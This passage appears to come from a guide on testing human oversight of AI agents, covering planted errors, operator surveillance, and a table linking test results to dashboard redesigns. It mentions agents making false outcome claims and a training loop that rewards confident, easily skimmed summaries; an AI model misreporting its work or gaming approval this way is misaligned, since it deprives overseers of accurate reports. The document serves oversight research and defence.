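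Planted errors give the most direct evidence, but in a live system they must be harmless. If an operator approves a faulty switch, the software has to block it and immediately tell the operator it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but one miss is weak grounds for retraining. Even after a year of weekly tests, an operator who catches 25 of 50 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Results pooled across operators are more useful for judging the dashboard.

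Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data for performance reviews. Operators who know that the company measures their review time can also inflate it by leaving the screen open while they are away. A team can reduce both problems by reporting results per screen and leaving out names.

The company should be especially careful with approval rates if it also trains agents on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which tired operators approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training then produces more of them. The company should have a sample of approvals independently audited before treating approval rates as evidence of good work.

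### From test results to design changes

Zhu and Cai argue that human involvement should be evaluated as a control channel with its own failure modes, such as prompts that come too often, are too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. The table lists likely causes of common test results, but a second test with new faults has to confirm each one. The pattern in the first row resembles what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported for their new interface, although the time saving in their study may have been due to chance.

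| Result | Likely design fault | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Review is faster, detection is unchanged and confidence is higher | Check marks or tidy summaries reassure people without exposing errors | Print the value from the log and what each check covered, and mark what nobody checked |
| Operators catch visible failures but miss silent defects | The screen draws attention only to failed checks | List the agent's assumptions and the requirements that no check covers |
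| Operators miss omitted events with the digest but find them in the log | The author of the digest decides what to leave out | Count changes and skipped items by rule before anyone writes the digest |
| Operators accept false outcome claims | The evidence link is missing or leads to the agent's own message | Link to the check itself, and show "unverified" if there was none |
| Detection and false rejections both rise, with no gain in d′ | General warnings make people suspicious of everything | Replace them with a specific doubt about a specific item |
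| Operators open the right evidence but misread it | The record shows a value with nothing to compare it with | Show the expected value next to the actual one |
| Operators can recall the facts but not what will happen next | The screen lists events without their consequences | Add the effect to each line, such as who will get a wrong bill |
| Operators notice the fault after the deadline | The fault is below the first screen or waits for the next digest | Move it up a level, or let it interrupt |
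| Operators recognize the fault but choose a harmful remedy | The options don't show what they will undo or destroy | State the result, the loss and the time limit beside each option |
| Detection falls as the session goes on | Operators handle too many requests | Cut or group requests, and limit the length of a session |
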